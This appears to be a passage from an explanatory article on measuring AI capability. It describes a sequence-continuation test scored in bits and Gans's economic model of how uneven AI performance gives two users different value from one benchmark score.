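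Of 151 candidate sequences, 51 passed all the checks, one of which rejects a sequence if an equally simple rule would continue it differently. Hernández-Orallo gave these sequences to 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Models failed more often on harder sequences, with a correlation of −0.79 between difficulty in bits and success. A simpler measure, how improbable the reference model finds the visible part of the sequence, had a correlation of −0.68 with success, and with 51 sequences the advantage of the full measure is uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated success rate fell below one in three at about 190 bits. The hardest sequence was rated at 380 bits, so the test could also measure stronger models.

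The scale still depends partly on people. The reference model learned from human text, and Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the questions favour English and Western culture. The numbers also depend on which reference model is used. With Microsoft's Phi-4 in that role, GPT-5.6 Sol's threshold was 178 bits instead of 190. Jaggedness is a departure from the human pattern, so a scale without people can't measure it. C-test ONE could show that one model continues sequences better than another, but people would have to take the test too to show whether that ability was a peak or a valley.

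### Why two users get different value from one score

Users differ as well as models. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains the consequences with a simple economic model. Imagine tasks arranged along a line, with similar tasks close together. At some points the AI knows the answer, and between them it has to estimate from the nearest points it knows. In a gap of length X, the expected squared error at a distance d from one end is

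d(X − d) / X

This is zero at the ends, highest in the middle, and X/6 on average. Using the AI for a task has a value of 1 − error / q, where q is the user's tolerance for error, and not using it has a value of 0.

Gans pictures the known points as the pylons of a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. With q = 1, the average results are:

| | Short spans | Long spans |
|---|---|---|
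| Average error | 2 / 6 ≈ 0.33 | 8 / 6 ≈ 1.33 |
| Average value | 0.67 | −0.33 |

A benchmark that takes half its tasks from each kind of span would report an average value of 0.17, which suggests that the AI is worth using. Now take two firms that both read this score. The first has 80% of its tasks in the short spans, and the second has 80% in the long ones:

First firm: 0.8 × 0.67 − 0.2 × 0.33 ≈ 0.47

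Second firm: 0.2 × 0.67 − 0.8 × 0.33 ≈ −0.13

The first firm gains nearly three times the gain predicted from the benchmark, while the second would be better off without the AI. The second firm isn't especially unlucky, because long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so 80% of tasks spread evenly along it will fall in one. The average task therefore falls in a span of 6.8 metres, even though the average span is 5 metres, an effect statisticians call the inspection paradox.

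With a profile showing which tasks fell in the short spans, the second firm could use the AI only for those and gain 0.2 × 0.67 ≈ 0.13 instead of losing the same amount.

A better AI would also help. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which raises their values to 0.83 and 0.33 and the second firm's average to 0.43. The long spans are still four times as long as the short ones, so the AI is as uneven as before in relative terms, but it is now worth using on average in every span. For a hospital with half the tolerance for error, the value in the long spans would still be negative, at −0.33. This fits both sides of the dispute between Pueyo and Mollick, since the same unevenness can stop mattering to one user while still mattering to another.

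Gans (2026) derives these results from assumptions in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* and doesn't fit them to any real system. Real tasks also don't lie along a line, and nobody can see where a model's known points are. The reweighting carries over most easily, because it needs only a score for each kind of task and a record of how often a user meets each kind. Gans therefore asks AI companies to report performance by task category, and suggests that organisations consider auditing their own tasks before committing to a system.
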